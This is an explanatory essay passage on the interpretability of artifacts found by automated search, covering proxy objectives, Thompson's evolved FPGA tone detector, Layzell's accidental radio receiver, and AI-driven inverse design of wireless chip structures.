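# How interpretable are artifacts produced by automated design and optimization?

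## What it means to understand a machine-designed artifact

Automated design uses a computer procedure to find a design that a person would otherwise have to work out. People decide what the design should achieve and which kinds of design the computer may consider. The computer then tries candidates, sometimes millions, and keeps the ones that do best. Engineers have found circuits, chip layouts, neural networks and programs this way, and AI systems now find mathematical proofs. The product of a design process is called an *artifact*.

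An artifact can work well even if nobody knows how it works. For some purposes this is fine, since someone who needs a good delivery route for tomorrow can compare its length with the alternatives and drive it. It becomes a problem when people rely on an artifact in untested conditions, because test results only show how it behaved in the tests. To predict how it will behave in other conditions, people need either more tests or some knowledge of its mechanism.

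Software has turned this into an everyday problem. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the AI-generated share of the company's new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). More than 15,000 professional developers answered a survey for JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), and on average they estimated that AI agents had written about 47% of their previous month's code with no human writing at all. Understanding has not kept up. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Another 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they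 mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. (A company that sells AI code review sponsored that survey, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

How far people can understand a machine-made design depends a good deal on how they set up the search that found it.

### The search loop

Nearly all automated design has the same three parts. The *search space* is the set of candidate designs that the search may consider. The *objective* is the score that the search maximises or minimises, called fitness, reward or cost in different fields. The loop proposes a candidate, scores it, keeps or drops it, and uses the survivors to propose the next one.

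Automated design methods differ mostly in how they propose new candidates. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, each a string of symbols, and makes new ones by splicing two good strings together and changing a few symbols at random. When a neural network is trained, the candidate is its numerical settings, which the training process shifts slightly in whatever direction lowers the error. In some recent systems, a language model receives the best programs so far and writes a variation on them. None of these methods requires anyone to know why a candidate scored well.

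Search spaces are usually too large to search exhaustively. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, the engineer Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit to tell two tones apart. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits, so there were 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible candidates, a number with 542 digits. Any search covers only a tiny fraction of so large a space, so its result is a good candidate that it happened to reach. That candidate is probably not the best one, and some of its features may have no purpose.

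The objective warrants more scrutiny than the loop. People want an artifact that meets a *specification*, a statement of what the artifact must do in every condition that matters. Complete specifications are rare, and checking every candidate against one would take too long. So the objective is often a *proxy*, a quickly computed measure that stands in for the quantity people care about. For example, a delivery company that wants satisfied customers might score its routes by distance.

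*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) lists properties that people may want from a learned system in addition to its main task, including fairness, privacy and robustness, meaning that performance holds up when the inputs or parameters vary. A proxy can omit many such properties, and a search does not select for a property that its objective omits. If a robust design and a fragile one get the same score, chance determines which one the search returns.

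### Why human designs tend to be legible

An artifact's *legibility* is how well a competent person who inspects it can say what its parts do and predict its behaviour in untested conditions. Human engineers make their designs fairly legible without aiming to, because they could not do their work otherwise.

In Thompson's account of conventional circuit design, an engineer who wanted to make full use of a circuit's physics would need the coupled differential equations for every piece of metal, oxide and doped silicon in it, and would have to consider them at every stage of the design. Nobody can do that, so engineers break the circuit into smaller parts that they can understand individually, and restrict how the parts interact so that they can understand the interactions too. Then they repeat both steps at higher levels, treating each finished part as a single unit.

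A *functional decomposition* divides a system into parts with separate roles that people can understand one at a time. A pocket calculator, for instance, has a keypad reader, an arithmetic unit and a display driver. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which contain logic gates, but an engineer working on the display does not need to think about any of them.

*Design rules* restrict interaction to keep a design within a simplified model that people can reason about. The clock in a digital circuit is an example. A logic gate is a high-gain arrangement of a few transistors, and its output voltage can sit anywhere between two limits. If gates feed back into one another freely, the intermediate voltages and exact delays matter. A clock allows feedback to take effect only on its ticks, so every gate has time between ticks to settle at fully high or fully low, and engineers can treat its output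 as 0 or 1 and ignore the voltages.

The drawback is that the rule also excludes some circuits that would work. In *Explorations in design space*, Thompson et al. (1999) hypothesize that conventional methods stay within constrained regions of the space of possible circuits and leave most of it unexplored.

An automated search scores the behaviour of whole candidates, so a tangled design that scores well beats a tidy one that scores slightly worse. There is still one general argument for expecting some order. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 pieces each. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and it falls apart if he is interrupted. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten pieces and joins those. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each piece added, Tempus takes about four thousand times as long per watch. Simon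 concluded that complex forms evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms, which would favour systems built of parts within parts.

That is a reason not to assume that blind search always produces a tangled design. It seems weaker for a search on a computer, though, because the computer stores its best candidates and nothing falls apart between steps. Later in *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon thought that complex systems without a hierarchy might largely escape human understanding, because analysing one would mean following the interactions of all its elementary parts, which is more than a person can remember or calculate.

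Engineers can make the result of a search easier to follow by admitting only candidates that consist of standard modules, forbidding feedback without a clock, or penalizing length. Each of these constraints may also keep the search from finding the best candidates. Thompson imposed none of them, so that the circuit could use every physical property of its components.

### Readable and legible

*Readability*, as distinct from legibility, is how easily a person can follow an artifact's notation line by line. A short Python program with sensible variable names is far more readable than a string of 1,800 bits, but someone can follow every line and still not see what the lines achieve together. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, found this in programs that a search had evolved with the help of language models. Anyone who codes could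 read the programs, but even specialists in the problem found them largely opaque.

Herrmann and Pallez judged the programs by a definition from *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016), under which a method is interpretable "if a user can correctly and efficiently predict the method's ...". Efficiency matters because a person with enough time can correctly predict any program's output by executing it by hand, without gaining any insight into it. To predict efficiently, the user needs a mental model that is smaller than the artifact itself.

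Kim and colleagues tested their definition in a pilot study. Their method summarises a large collection of images by picking both typical examples and atypical ones, which they call criticisms. Participants saw six groups of animals, such as several species of fox, and had to assign a new picture to the right group. With both typical and atypical examples, they were right 87.5% of the time and took 1.37 minutes per question. With the full set of raw images, they were right 56% of the time and took 1.86 minutes. Typical examples alone gave 75% accuracy but the fastest answers, at 1.04 minutes, so the explanation that leads to the most accurate predictions need not lead to the fastest. The study had only four participants, a weakness Jitkrittum (2017) also raised in reading-group slides on the paper, so it is more useful as an example of how to measure interpretability than for its numbers.

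The Kim test is also incomplete, because people can learn to predict an artifact's usual results from long experience, as drivers do with cars, without knowing what any part does. Their predictions are likely to fail once conditions change. Legibility therefore also requires an account of the parts and predictions that hold in conditions nobody has tested.

### Understanding and verification

*Verification* means establishing that an artifact meets its specification. People can do this without understanding the artifact, and understanding it doesn't guarantee that it meets the specification.

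The strongest kind of verification is proof, a logical derivation showing that the artifact meets the specification on every input. Exhaustive checking shows the same thing by running every possible input, which is practical only when there are few of them. A program that takes a four-digit number has 10,000 possible inputs, but one that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is too many for any computer to run. Most artifacts can only be tested on a sample of inputs, which shows how they behave on that sample and gives stronger or weaker grounds for guessing how they behave on the rest.

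Sometimes people can rely on a *trusted checker*, a small, well-understood program that accepts or rejects an artifact, instead of understanding the artifact themselves. If a search returns two numbers as the factors of a third, anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying them, without knowing how the search found them. Similarly, proof-checking programs accept a mathematical proof only if each step follows from fixed rules. But no checker can detect that people wrote down the wrong specification.

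Inspection can reveal errors that testing misses. Suppose a company needs a program that decides whether a year is a leap year. The specification is the calendar rule that a leap year must be divisible by 4, and a century year must also be divisible by 400. Program A implements the full rule, while program B checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. Both programs pass tests on every year from 1901 to 2099, because the only century year in that range is 2000, which is divisible by 400. Program B will wrongly classify 2100 as a leap year.

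The test results are the same for both programs. Random tests over a wider range would often miss the fault too. The programs disagree on only three years in any span of 400, so testing a hundred different years picked at random from such a span would miss all three about 42% of the time. A person who knows the calendar can see within seconds of reading program B that the century exception is missing, and then knows which years to try.

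Suppose a search had written the program, maximizing the number of tests passed with a small penalty for length. It would have selected program B, which passes the same tests and is shorter. The search would have worked correctly, but its objective covered only 199 of the years that the specification covers.

Program C is odder. If the year is divisible by 25, it checks whether the year is also divisible by 16; otherwise it checks whether the year is divisible by 4. The program is short and readable, but it contains neither 100 nor 400, and most people could not tell at a glance whether it is correct. It is correct for every year. A year not divisible by 25 cannot be a century year, so the ordinary rule of four applies. A year divisible by both 25 and 16 is a multiple of 400, so it is a leap year. A year divisible by 25 but not by 16 is not a leap year, because it is either not a multiple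 of 4 or a century year that is not a multiple of 400.

Anyone who has followed that argument both understands program C and has verified it. Someone who hasn't could compare it with program A on all 10,000 four-digit years and trust it over that range without understanding it. They could also discard program C and use program A. This is an example of *simplification after the fact*, in which a person or machine replaces a found artifact with a shorter or clearer one that does the same job.

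Real programs are much longer than this, and people may not take the time to inspect them. Spinellis (2026) observes in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that programmers who worked without AI on unfamiliar code had to understand it first, or their changes would fail. But when an AI-generated change has already passed its automated tests, a reviewer can approve it without understanding it.

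### Four questions to ask of an artifact

Much of what people need to know about a machine-designed artifact comes out in the answers to four questions.

1. How free was the search? Engineers may have confined it to standard parts and familiar design rules, or they may have let it use anything that raised the score.
2. How complete was the specification? The conditions that the objective left out are the likeliest places for a surprise, as the year 2100 was for program B.
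3. What did people check? They may have a proof, an exhaustive check or a set of samples, and they may have checked the property they cared about or only a proxy for it.
4. Who understood the result, and at what cost? It might be the people who ran the search, outside experts years later, or nobody. The work might take a few minutes of reading, or long experiments of the kind that scientists perform on things they did not build.

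## A tone detector evolved on a reconfigurable chip

Thompson evolved his tone detector at the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s. It was the first circuit evolved directly on this kind of reconfigurable chip. By 1999, Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell had worked out most of the mechanism, although they could not explain one part of it. The circuit therefore only partly deserves its reputation as a standard example of a machine-made design that works for reasons nobody understands.

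### The chip and the task

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip that people can rewire by writing to its memory. It contains a grid of small cells, and the bits in memory determine what each cell computes and where its signals go. The XC6216, the Xilinx FPGA that Thompson used, has 64 rows of 64 cells. Each cell exchanges signals with its neighbours to the north, east, south and west. It applies a simple logic function, such as AND, to two or three incoming signals. In each direction it sends out either the result or a signal that arrived from another side, so it can relay signals between its neighbours while computing something else.

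Thompson limited the search to a 10 by 10 corner of the grid. Each of the 100 cells needs 18 bits, so each candidate string has 1,800 bits. He fixed the positions of the input and output but imposed no other rules on the wiring. He didn't need to screen out dangerous candidates, because no setting of these bits can damage the chip.

The task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, both of them square waves, which jump between a high and a low voltage. Ideally, the output would be a steady 5 volts for one tone and a steady 0 volts for the other. A circuit with a clock can do this easily by counting the ticks between one rise of the input and the next. Thompson provided no clock, and no components outside the chip that could serve as a timer.

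A cell responds in under five nanoseconds, while one tone repeats every millisecond and the other every tenth of a millisecond. If a cell took one second to respond, the slower tone would repeat about every two days and the faster one about every five and a half hours. Many people thought 100 cells could not do the job alone.

### The search and its objective

The genetic algorithm started with 50 random strings. A desktop computer loaded each one onto the real chip, fed tones into the resulting circuit and scored its output. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The algorithm bred the other 49 from parent strings, favoring those with high scores, and randomly changed an average of 2.7 bits per string.

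Each test consisted of ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone, in random order. For every burst, an analogue integrator added up the output voltage over the half second and produced one reading. Thompson combined the ten readings into a score:

fitness = 1/10 × | k₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

If the output is high for one tone and low for the other, one sum is large and the other is small, so the circuit scores well. If the output is the same for both tones, the sums nearly cancel. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so either tone could produce the high output.

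Thompson set the constants k₁ and k₂ to 1/30730.746 and 1/30527.973 so that a circuit that merely copies its input to its output would score zero. Such a circuit is useless, and it should score zero anyway because a square wave is high half the time at any frequency. But when both constants were 1, small frequency-dependent effects in the measurement raised the scores of these circuits slightly, and the search got stuck on them.

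Thompson had also tried a cruder objective based only on whether the output voltage was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, but those experiments failed. This kind of search needs a score that rises with small improvements, and he warned that devising one can be a substantial task.

The best of the 50 random circuits put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input, and scored above zero only because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit was more or less copying its input. By generation 1,100, its output was almost perfectly steady for the 1 kHz tone but still copied the 10 kHz one. Later circuits lost this tidy behaviour and produced strange waveforms that gradually came closer to the target. Thompson wrote that the waveforms of generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 2,800, the output had also swapped over, becoming low for 1 kHz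 and high for 10 kHz. The last stray spikes vanished around generation 4,100, and Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one.

The run took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent playing five seconds of tones to each circuit. Thompson worked on another project in the meantime, so the search itself required no human time.

The population had become genetically similar before its scores began to rise, and textbook theory expects a genetic algorithm to stall at that point. Gordon and Bentley, in *On Evolvable Hardware*, attribute the later progress to mutations that left the score unchanged. These mutations let the population drift through many equally good designs until it reached one that a further mutation could improve. They can also fill a design with features that do nothing, and Thompson's final circuit had many of these.

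### The working part of the circuit

To find the cells that mattered, Thompson first traced every path through which a signal could reach the output. That left about half of the cells and wires. A program then picked a cell at random and *clamped* it, forcing the cell's own output to a constant 0 or 1. If the circuit got worse, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the clamp in place and tried another cell.

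Some cells in the top-left corner had so little influence that the program missed it, but clamping all of them together noticeably worsened the circuit's performance. Thompson checked these cells by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. He found that the circuit needed only 32 cells. He thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer would have needed considerably more silicon for the same job, but conceded that a "genius" designer might prove him wrong.

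Some of the cells that Thompson could not clamp without impairing the circuit had no connected path to the output. Clamping one in the top-left corner caused a few stray output pulses or a slightly late response. Clamping one at the bottom right made the circuit fail badly, although no other cell used its computed result. Two active signals did pass through that cell on their way to other cells. He suspected that the unconnected cells affected their immediate neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

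Even an engineer who read the circuit diagram correctly would wrongly conclude that those cells could be removed. The diagram shows only the connections that the chip's designers intended, but the search scored each circuit on all of the chip's actual physical behavior.

### Temperature and position

The objective covered two tones, on one patch of one chip, at whatever temperatures occurred in one laboratory. Thompson tested the circuit outside those conditions.

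The circuit also handled most other frequencies well, although the search had never tested them. The output was a steady 5 volts above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts below 1.6 kHz. Between those limits it flickered, spending more time at 0 volts as the frequency fell.

Temperature affected the circuit more. The chip's case had been at about 31°C during evolution, give or take 5 degrees, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone began to drop out briefly. When he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening, the output for the 1 kHz tone was faulty instead. A circuit without a clock can measure time only by how fast its own components react, and that depends on temperature. Ordinary digital circuits usually behave the same way at every temperature until they reach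 a limit and fail.

Next he loaded the final population onto a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The individual that had been fittest lost about 7% of its score, but another came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. When he moved this new population back to the old region, its fittest individual got worse and a different one worked perfectly.

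Layzell later found something similar with faults. According to Gordon and Bentley, when a fault disabled the best circuit in certain evolved populations, another member often still worked, because descendants of earlier, quite different designs had survived in the population. This helps engineers who keep the whole population and can retest it, but not those who have copied a single circuit onto many chips.

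### How Thompson and Layzell took the circuit apart

At first, Thompson and Layzell could only speculate about how the circuit told the tones apart. They did not assume that it was divided into parts with distinct functions, since nothing in the search had favoured such a structure. They also expected to learn little from its output, because any circuit that does the job well produces much the same output, whatever its mechanism. They needed to look inside the circuit, or put it under abnormal conditions and see what changed.

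They had a surprisingly large set of tools for this, some of them closer to neuroscience than to electronics:

- Clamping parts of the circuit, feeding it unusual inputs, and changing its temperature or supply voltage.
- Probing internal signals, although each extra connection can disturb the circuit or stop it from working.
- Simulating the circuit, or analysing by ordinary theory whichever parts allow it.
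- Rebuilding the circuit from separate small chips, whose signals are easier to reach.
- Measuring power consumption and radio emissions, both of which reveal whether voltages are changing.
- Examining the circuit's evolutionary ancestors and its relatives in the final population.

They first drew the circuit as a logic diagram, as if every cell were an ordinary logic gate. They knew this description was incomplete, because the diagram contained several feedback loops with no clock to control them. Still, it divided the circuit into three parts, which they labelled A, B and C. Parts A and B contained loops that could oscillate. Part C was a single loop that fed its output back to itself, and it produced the output of the whole circuit.

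The diagram also showed that a high input breaks every loop in parts A and B. An AND gate with a 0 at one input outputs 0 whatever its other input is, and an OR gate with a 1 at one input likewise always outputs 1. A high input sets off a cascade of these effects, and within 20 nanoseconds every gate in A and B settles at a fixed value, where it stays until the input goes low again. The loop in part C normally settles too.

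An oscilloscope then showed that the output changed only when the input fell from high to low, and that a single pulse was enough to change it. The search had never required this behavior. The output went high after a 50-microsecond pulse (the high half of one 10 kHz cycle) and low after a 500-microsecond pulse (the high half of one 1 kHz cycle). The circuit responded within 200 nanoseconds. So it was measuring the length of each high pulse, and the time between pulses had no effect.

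These two findings were hard to reconcile. If all the gates stop changing within 20 nanoseconds, the circuit is inactive for nearly the whole pulse, yet its behaviour immediately afterwards depends on how long the pulse was. Thompson and Layzell looked for hidden activity in several ways:

- They measured power consumption, which fell to its resting level during the pulse.
- They routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. Some of these probes broke the circuit, but they managed to watch at least one signal from every loop while it was working, and saw no activity during a pulse.
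- They built a small detector from two spare cells to catch pulses too brief to see from outside. It caught nothing in any of the loops.

They also tried to reproduce the behaviour elsewhere. A computer simulation never distinguished the tones, even when they varied the delays and stray electrical effects extensively, though it confirmed that the circuit settles within tens of nanoseconds. A copy built from separate chips, with similar relative delays, didn't distinguish the tones either. The behaviour seemed to depend on something particular to the FPGA that neither version included.

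Thompson and Layzell found the best clue in the evolutionary record, when they went back to the first ancestor that had responded to frequency at all. Its output stayed low during a pulse and then oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details such as where a cell took an input that it didn't use. Such differences wouldn't change how a digital design behaves, but their effect here fits a mechanism that depends on small electrical properties of the chip.

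The final circuit works in a similar way. When a pulse ends, part A starts to oscillate in one of two patterns, depending on the pulse's length. In roughly the first 100 nanoseconds, parts B and C turn the difference between the patterns into a steady high or low output. Part C then holds that output while the rest of the circuit keeps oscillating. Thompson and Layzell understood B and C well enough to reproduce their role in simulation.

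This also explained the unconnected cells. They all lie on or beside the paths that carry signals from A to B and C, and the circuit is very sensitive to delays along those paths. When Thompson and Layzell varied the delays in their simulation, the effect was much like interfering with the cells. The cells fine-tune the timing of nearby signals and take no part in the logic.

They could not identify the physical effect that records the length of the pulse. They had ruled out circuit activity, heating of the chip by its own current, and metastability, in which a gate stays between 0 and 1 for a while. Their best guess was that an unknown *parasitic capacitance*, an unintended ability of parts of the chip to store charge, slowly charges or discharges during the pulse and so changes how part A starts up. Several years later, Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* still described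 the timing mechanism as "possibly parasitic capacitance".

### What the analysis settled

Thompson and Layzell wanted to know whether the circuit would keep working, an engineering question they could answer without fully explaining how it worked. Circuits with uncontrolled feedback can behave normally for a long time and then suddenly change, perhaps permanently. The search tested each candidate for only five seconds, so it could easily have selected a circuit with that fault.

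Thompson and Layzell concluded that long-term misbehaviour was very unlikely because the circuit keeps resetting. Every time the input goes high, which happens at least a thousand times a second with these tones, the whole circuit returns to a fixed logical state, so an abnormal state has little chance to build up from one cycle to the next. Their argument depends only on a high input breaking the loops, not on the timing effect. It doesn't cover heat, or a different chip of the same model, on which they had already seen the circuit perform worse.

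Popular retellings tend to leave out this analysis, and some get the original experiment wrong. Thompson reported that clamping one of the unconnected cells had only a small effect, but a version quoted in a reader's comment on Hackaday's *On not designing circuits with evolutionary algorithms* (2012) says that disabling any one of five disconnected cells left the chip unable to tell the tones apart. *The Descent Of The Man-Made*, from Christ's College, Cambridge, asks readers how comfortable they would be on a plane piloted by "a chip no one understands". People understand the division of labour in Thompson's chip, its reset, its output stage and the role of its unconnected cells, but not how it stores the length of a pulse.

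Elektor's *Circuit Shorts*, a trade-press column, raises the more careful worry that a circuit people cannot fully understand is hard or even impossible to verify fully. That seems right, but a partial explanation can still settle a particular question, as it did here for long-term stability. Explaining 32 cells took two researchers a whole range of experiments, and their explanation was still incomplete.

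### Evolving circuits for robustness

To make the circuit less sensitive, Thompson proposed changing the objective so that a candidate would score well only if it worked under a range of conditions. He would test each candidate on about ten FPGAs from separate batches, chosen to be as different as possible, using electric heat pumps to hold them at different temperatures and varying the supply voltage. The search would take no longer, because the chips could run in parallel. He admitted that this might not work, since no set of chips can cover every combination of conditions.

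Gordon and Bentley explain in *Evolving Hardware* that he later listed the factors that had affected the tone detector, including temperature, power supply, manufacturing differences, nearby electronics and position on the chip. He then let the old population evolve further on five FPGAs held at the limits of those conditions. Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases. This is encouraging for such a simple change, but it doesn't guarantee that the circuits would work under untested conditions within those limits.

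Keeping the varied conditions in the objective also matters. Gordon and Bentley describe experiments in which Adrian Stoica and colleagues exposed circuits to extreme temperatures and let them evolve again until they recovered. After 200 generations, circuits that had worked perfectly at normal temperatures often did worse at those temperatures. That is acceptable for some uses. In *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery*, Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues (2004) re-evolved circuits in place at up to 280°C, with the aim of developing spacecraft that could repair their own electronics. A manufacturer who needs one design for every customer would want the same test to include both extreme and normal conditions.

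Varied testing doesn't always help. Miller and Thomson tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers, scoring candidates on only some of the 64 possible pairs. The search never found a circuit that was correct for the rest, even when it was given new random pairs each generation. Gordon and Bentley, who also review this work, contrast the result with Thompson's five chips.

This is probably because a circuit's behaviour usually changes gradually with temperature, so a circuit that works at both extremes has a fair chance of working in between. The same reasoning doesn't apply to multiplication, because a circuit can give the right answer for 5 × 6 and the wrong one for 5 × 7. When engineers choose which conditions to include in an objective, they are also making an assumption about how the artifact will behave between them.

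Evolving circuits in a simulator keeps them from relying on the quirks of one chip, but they can then rely on the quirks of the simulator. Gordon and Bentley mention circuits by John Koza's group that could not practically be built because they needed extremely high currents, which the simulator allowed. Stoica's group instead tested some of each generation in simulation and some on real hardware, so that designs had to work in both. The group evolved circuits that also worked on custom-made chips by using a later version of this approach and testing much more thoroughly.

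### A radio that nobody asked for

Layzell came to think that FPGAs were poor subjects for this kind of research, partly because test equipment can measure little of what happens inside them. *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) presents an alternative, a circuit board on which a computer sets switches that connect ordinary components in almost any arrangement. Layzell used the board to evolve oscillators, circuits that produce a regular signal without needing an input signal, from ten transistors, with a target frequency of 25 kHz.

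Transistors almost never form an oscillator by chance, so rewarding only oscillation would have given the search nothing to start from. As Bird and Layzell explain, Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output signal, even if the signal was only noise. Circuits also earned points for a frequency close to 25 kHz and for keeping that frequency constant over 20 samples taken within two milliseconds. Ten of 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

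Some of the other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that they did not oscillate stably. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, which stayed steady enough for two milliseconds to pass the test. The search had unintentionally produced a radio receiver. The circuit board's metal tracks served as its aerial, and an open switch provided the very high input resistance that such a receiver needs. People in the laboratory could raise the output voltage of some of these circuits by holding a hand nearby.

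Layzell wanted circuits that generate a signal, but as a proxy he measured only whether a suitable signal appeared at the output. A simulation would probably never have exposed the flaw in this proxy, because nobody would have thought to include the radio waves from the computers next to the bench.

The genuine oscillators had hidden dependencies of their own:

- Exchanging the transistors for nominally identical ones shifted the frequency by as much as 30%.
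- Some circuits from earlier experiments worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because current was flowing to ground through the measuring instrument.
- Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again after a reload, with the iron on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order.

Layzell confirmed the oscilloscope's role by adding an equivalent resistor to a simulation, which then worked. He could not explain the oscillators themselves. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance he expected in the real circuit did not oscillate, and he could not probe inside the switches, which almost certainly played a part.

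Bird and Layzell grant that constraints on the search would make such circuits more transparent, but point out that they would also remove the chance of finding new kinds of sensor. The radio was a failure as an oscillator, but it was the most interesting result of the experiment for the two researchers, who wanted to understand how new senses evolve.

### Attempts to repeat the experiment

Few people followed Thompson's exact approach, partly because Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series, to which his chip belonged, and manufacturers stopped documenting what the configuration bits in their FPGAs do. Without that information, a search cannot safely manipulate a chip's individual bits. This obstacle remained until 2015, when engineers worked out and published the configuration format for the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern FPGA.

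Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used that chip to revive the evolution of circuits that run without a clock. To check how much supposedly identical chips differ, they first designed a simple oscillator by hand, in which a signal passes through 96 blocks of the chip in turn, and loaded it onto four chips of the same model. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz across the four chips, a spread of almost 6%. Such differences affect circuits that run without a clock, which would otherwise hide them.

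They then evolved an oscillator, scoring each circuit by how close its pulse count over one second came to a target. The best circuit reached the maximum score, but its pulses were irregularly spaced and its frequency later strayed by as much as 100 Hz. Counting pulses does not penalize irregular spacing, and Whitley and colleagues suggest the short evaluation may have contributed to the instability.

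The evolved oscillator was also much more fragile than the one they had designed by hand. It produced no output on two other chips of the same model, and on a third it ran at a completely different frequency, about 30 kHz. When they heated the original chip to 62°C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero. After they refrigerated the chip at 7°C, the circuit produced no output for several minutes. In both cases the original behaviour came back as the chip returned to its normal operating temperature. Whitley and colleagues were also trying to evolve Thompson's tone detector again on the new chip, a task that takes far longer per experiment.

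## Wireless chip structures designed by inverse design

Thompson and Layzell could not reproduce their tone detector in a simulation. Simulation works far better for the metal structures that guide signals on a radio chip, because the laws of electromagnetism that govern them are well known. Engineers now design some of these structures by automated search and can predict quite accurately how each will behave before manufacture. Several of the researchers involved still say they don't understand their own designs.

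### What the metal does

Phones, car radars and satellites contain radio-frequency chips, which send and receive wireless signals. The chip's transistors amplify the signal. Its passive structures are pieces of shaped metal that add no power to the signal but filter it, split it, combine it with others or radiate it as an antenna.

Many passive structures are matching networks. Every component has an impedance, the ratio of voltage to current when a signal passes through it. Where two components with different impedances meet, part of the signal bounces back. An amplifier may work best with an impedance of a few ohms, while the impedance of the antenna or cable it feeds is usually 50 ohms, so engineers put a matching network between them.

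At 40 GHz, a signal's wavelength on a chip is only a few millimetres, so a structure half a millimetre wide is a noticeable fraction of it. At this scale, a metal strip's length, its width and the metal beside it all affect the signal, so the strip no longer acts as a simple wire. Kaushik Sengupta, who leads a Princeton group in this field, told Electronics For You that small changes in layout can have dramatic electromagnetic effects.

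Engineers normally design wireless chip structures from templates. They choose a known form, such as a spiral inductor or a transformer, and adjust its dimensions through repeated simulation, as *Inverse Design of Electromagnetic Structures via Local Geometry Parameterization* (2026) describes. The result is fairly easy to interpret because the engineer knew the role of each part before drawing it. But Karahan, Liu and Sengupta (2023), in *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, see no reason to believe that the templates come close to the best structures a factory could make.

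### Scattering parameters

Engineers specify a passive structure mainly by its *scattering parameters*, which relate the waves entering it to the waves leaving it. A signal can enter or leave at places called ports. For a structure with two ports, let a₁ and a₂ be the incoming waves and b₁ and b₂ the outgoing ones. Then:

b₁ = S₁₁a₁ + S₁₂a₂

b₂ = S₂₁a₁ + S₂₂a₂

S₁₁ describes how much of a wave entering port 1 comes back out, and S₂₁ describes how much gets through to port 2. Each is a complex number that gives the strength and timing of the outgoing wave, and each varies with frequency. The squared magnitude of S₂₁ is the fraction of the power that gets through. Engineers usually state this fraction in decibels, where a loss of 3 dB means about half the power gets through and a loss of 20 dB means 1% does.

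These numbers are an unusually complete specification because, at the frequencies they cover, they describe every effect a passive structure has on the rest of the chip, apart from stray radiation. An antenna's specification must also include how strongly it radiates in each direction. The numbers don't describe the structure's interior, so very different patterns of metal can meet the same specification.

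### From the response back to the pattern

*Inverse design* starts from the response engineers want and searches for a shape that produces it. Emir Ali Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published a general version of the method in *Nature Communications* in December 2024. They divide a small area of the chip into a grid of square pixels, each with or without metal. Their largest grid, 25 by 25 pixels, allows 2⁶²⁵ patterns, a number with 189 digits.

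Full electromagnetic simulation is too slow to score the many thousands of candidates that a search needs. *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* explains how the researchers avoided it:

1. They simulated a large set of patterns and used the results to train a neural network, which takes a picture of a pattern and predicts its scattering and radiation.
2. They generated 4,000 random patterns and had the network predict the behaviour of each.
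3. They kept the patterns that came closest to the wanted response, changed them at random to make 4,000 new ones, and repeated the process.

The method designed a structure 300 micrometres wide in about six minutes, compared with an estimated 21 days by traditional methods. The six minutes don't include the time spent simulating the training patterns or training the network.

The network's predictions only approximate the full simulation, so a search that keeps the best-scoring patterns will tend to favour those whose predicted performance is too high. Engineers can catch this by running the full simulation on the final pattern, which takes one slow calculation instead of thousands.

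Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California design chip components without a neural network. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes how their algorithm starts from an ordinary shape such as a spiral, adds or removes a pixel of metal, runs a full simulation and keeps the change only if performance improves. It can use up to seven stacked layers of metal, which allows about 10³²⁴ layouts for a single component. Chenna estimates that producing enough training data for a network would take decades.

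### What they built and measured

The Princeton researchers had some of their structures made in a standard commercial process, and the chips performed much as the network had predicted. The chips included a broadband amplifier with asymmetrical three-port structures (James, 2025, *Princeton Leverages AI to Take On the Legwork of Wireless Chip Design*).

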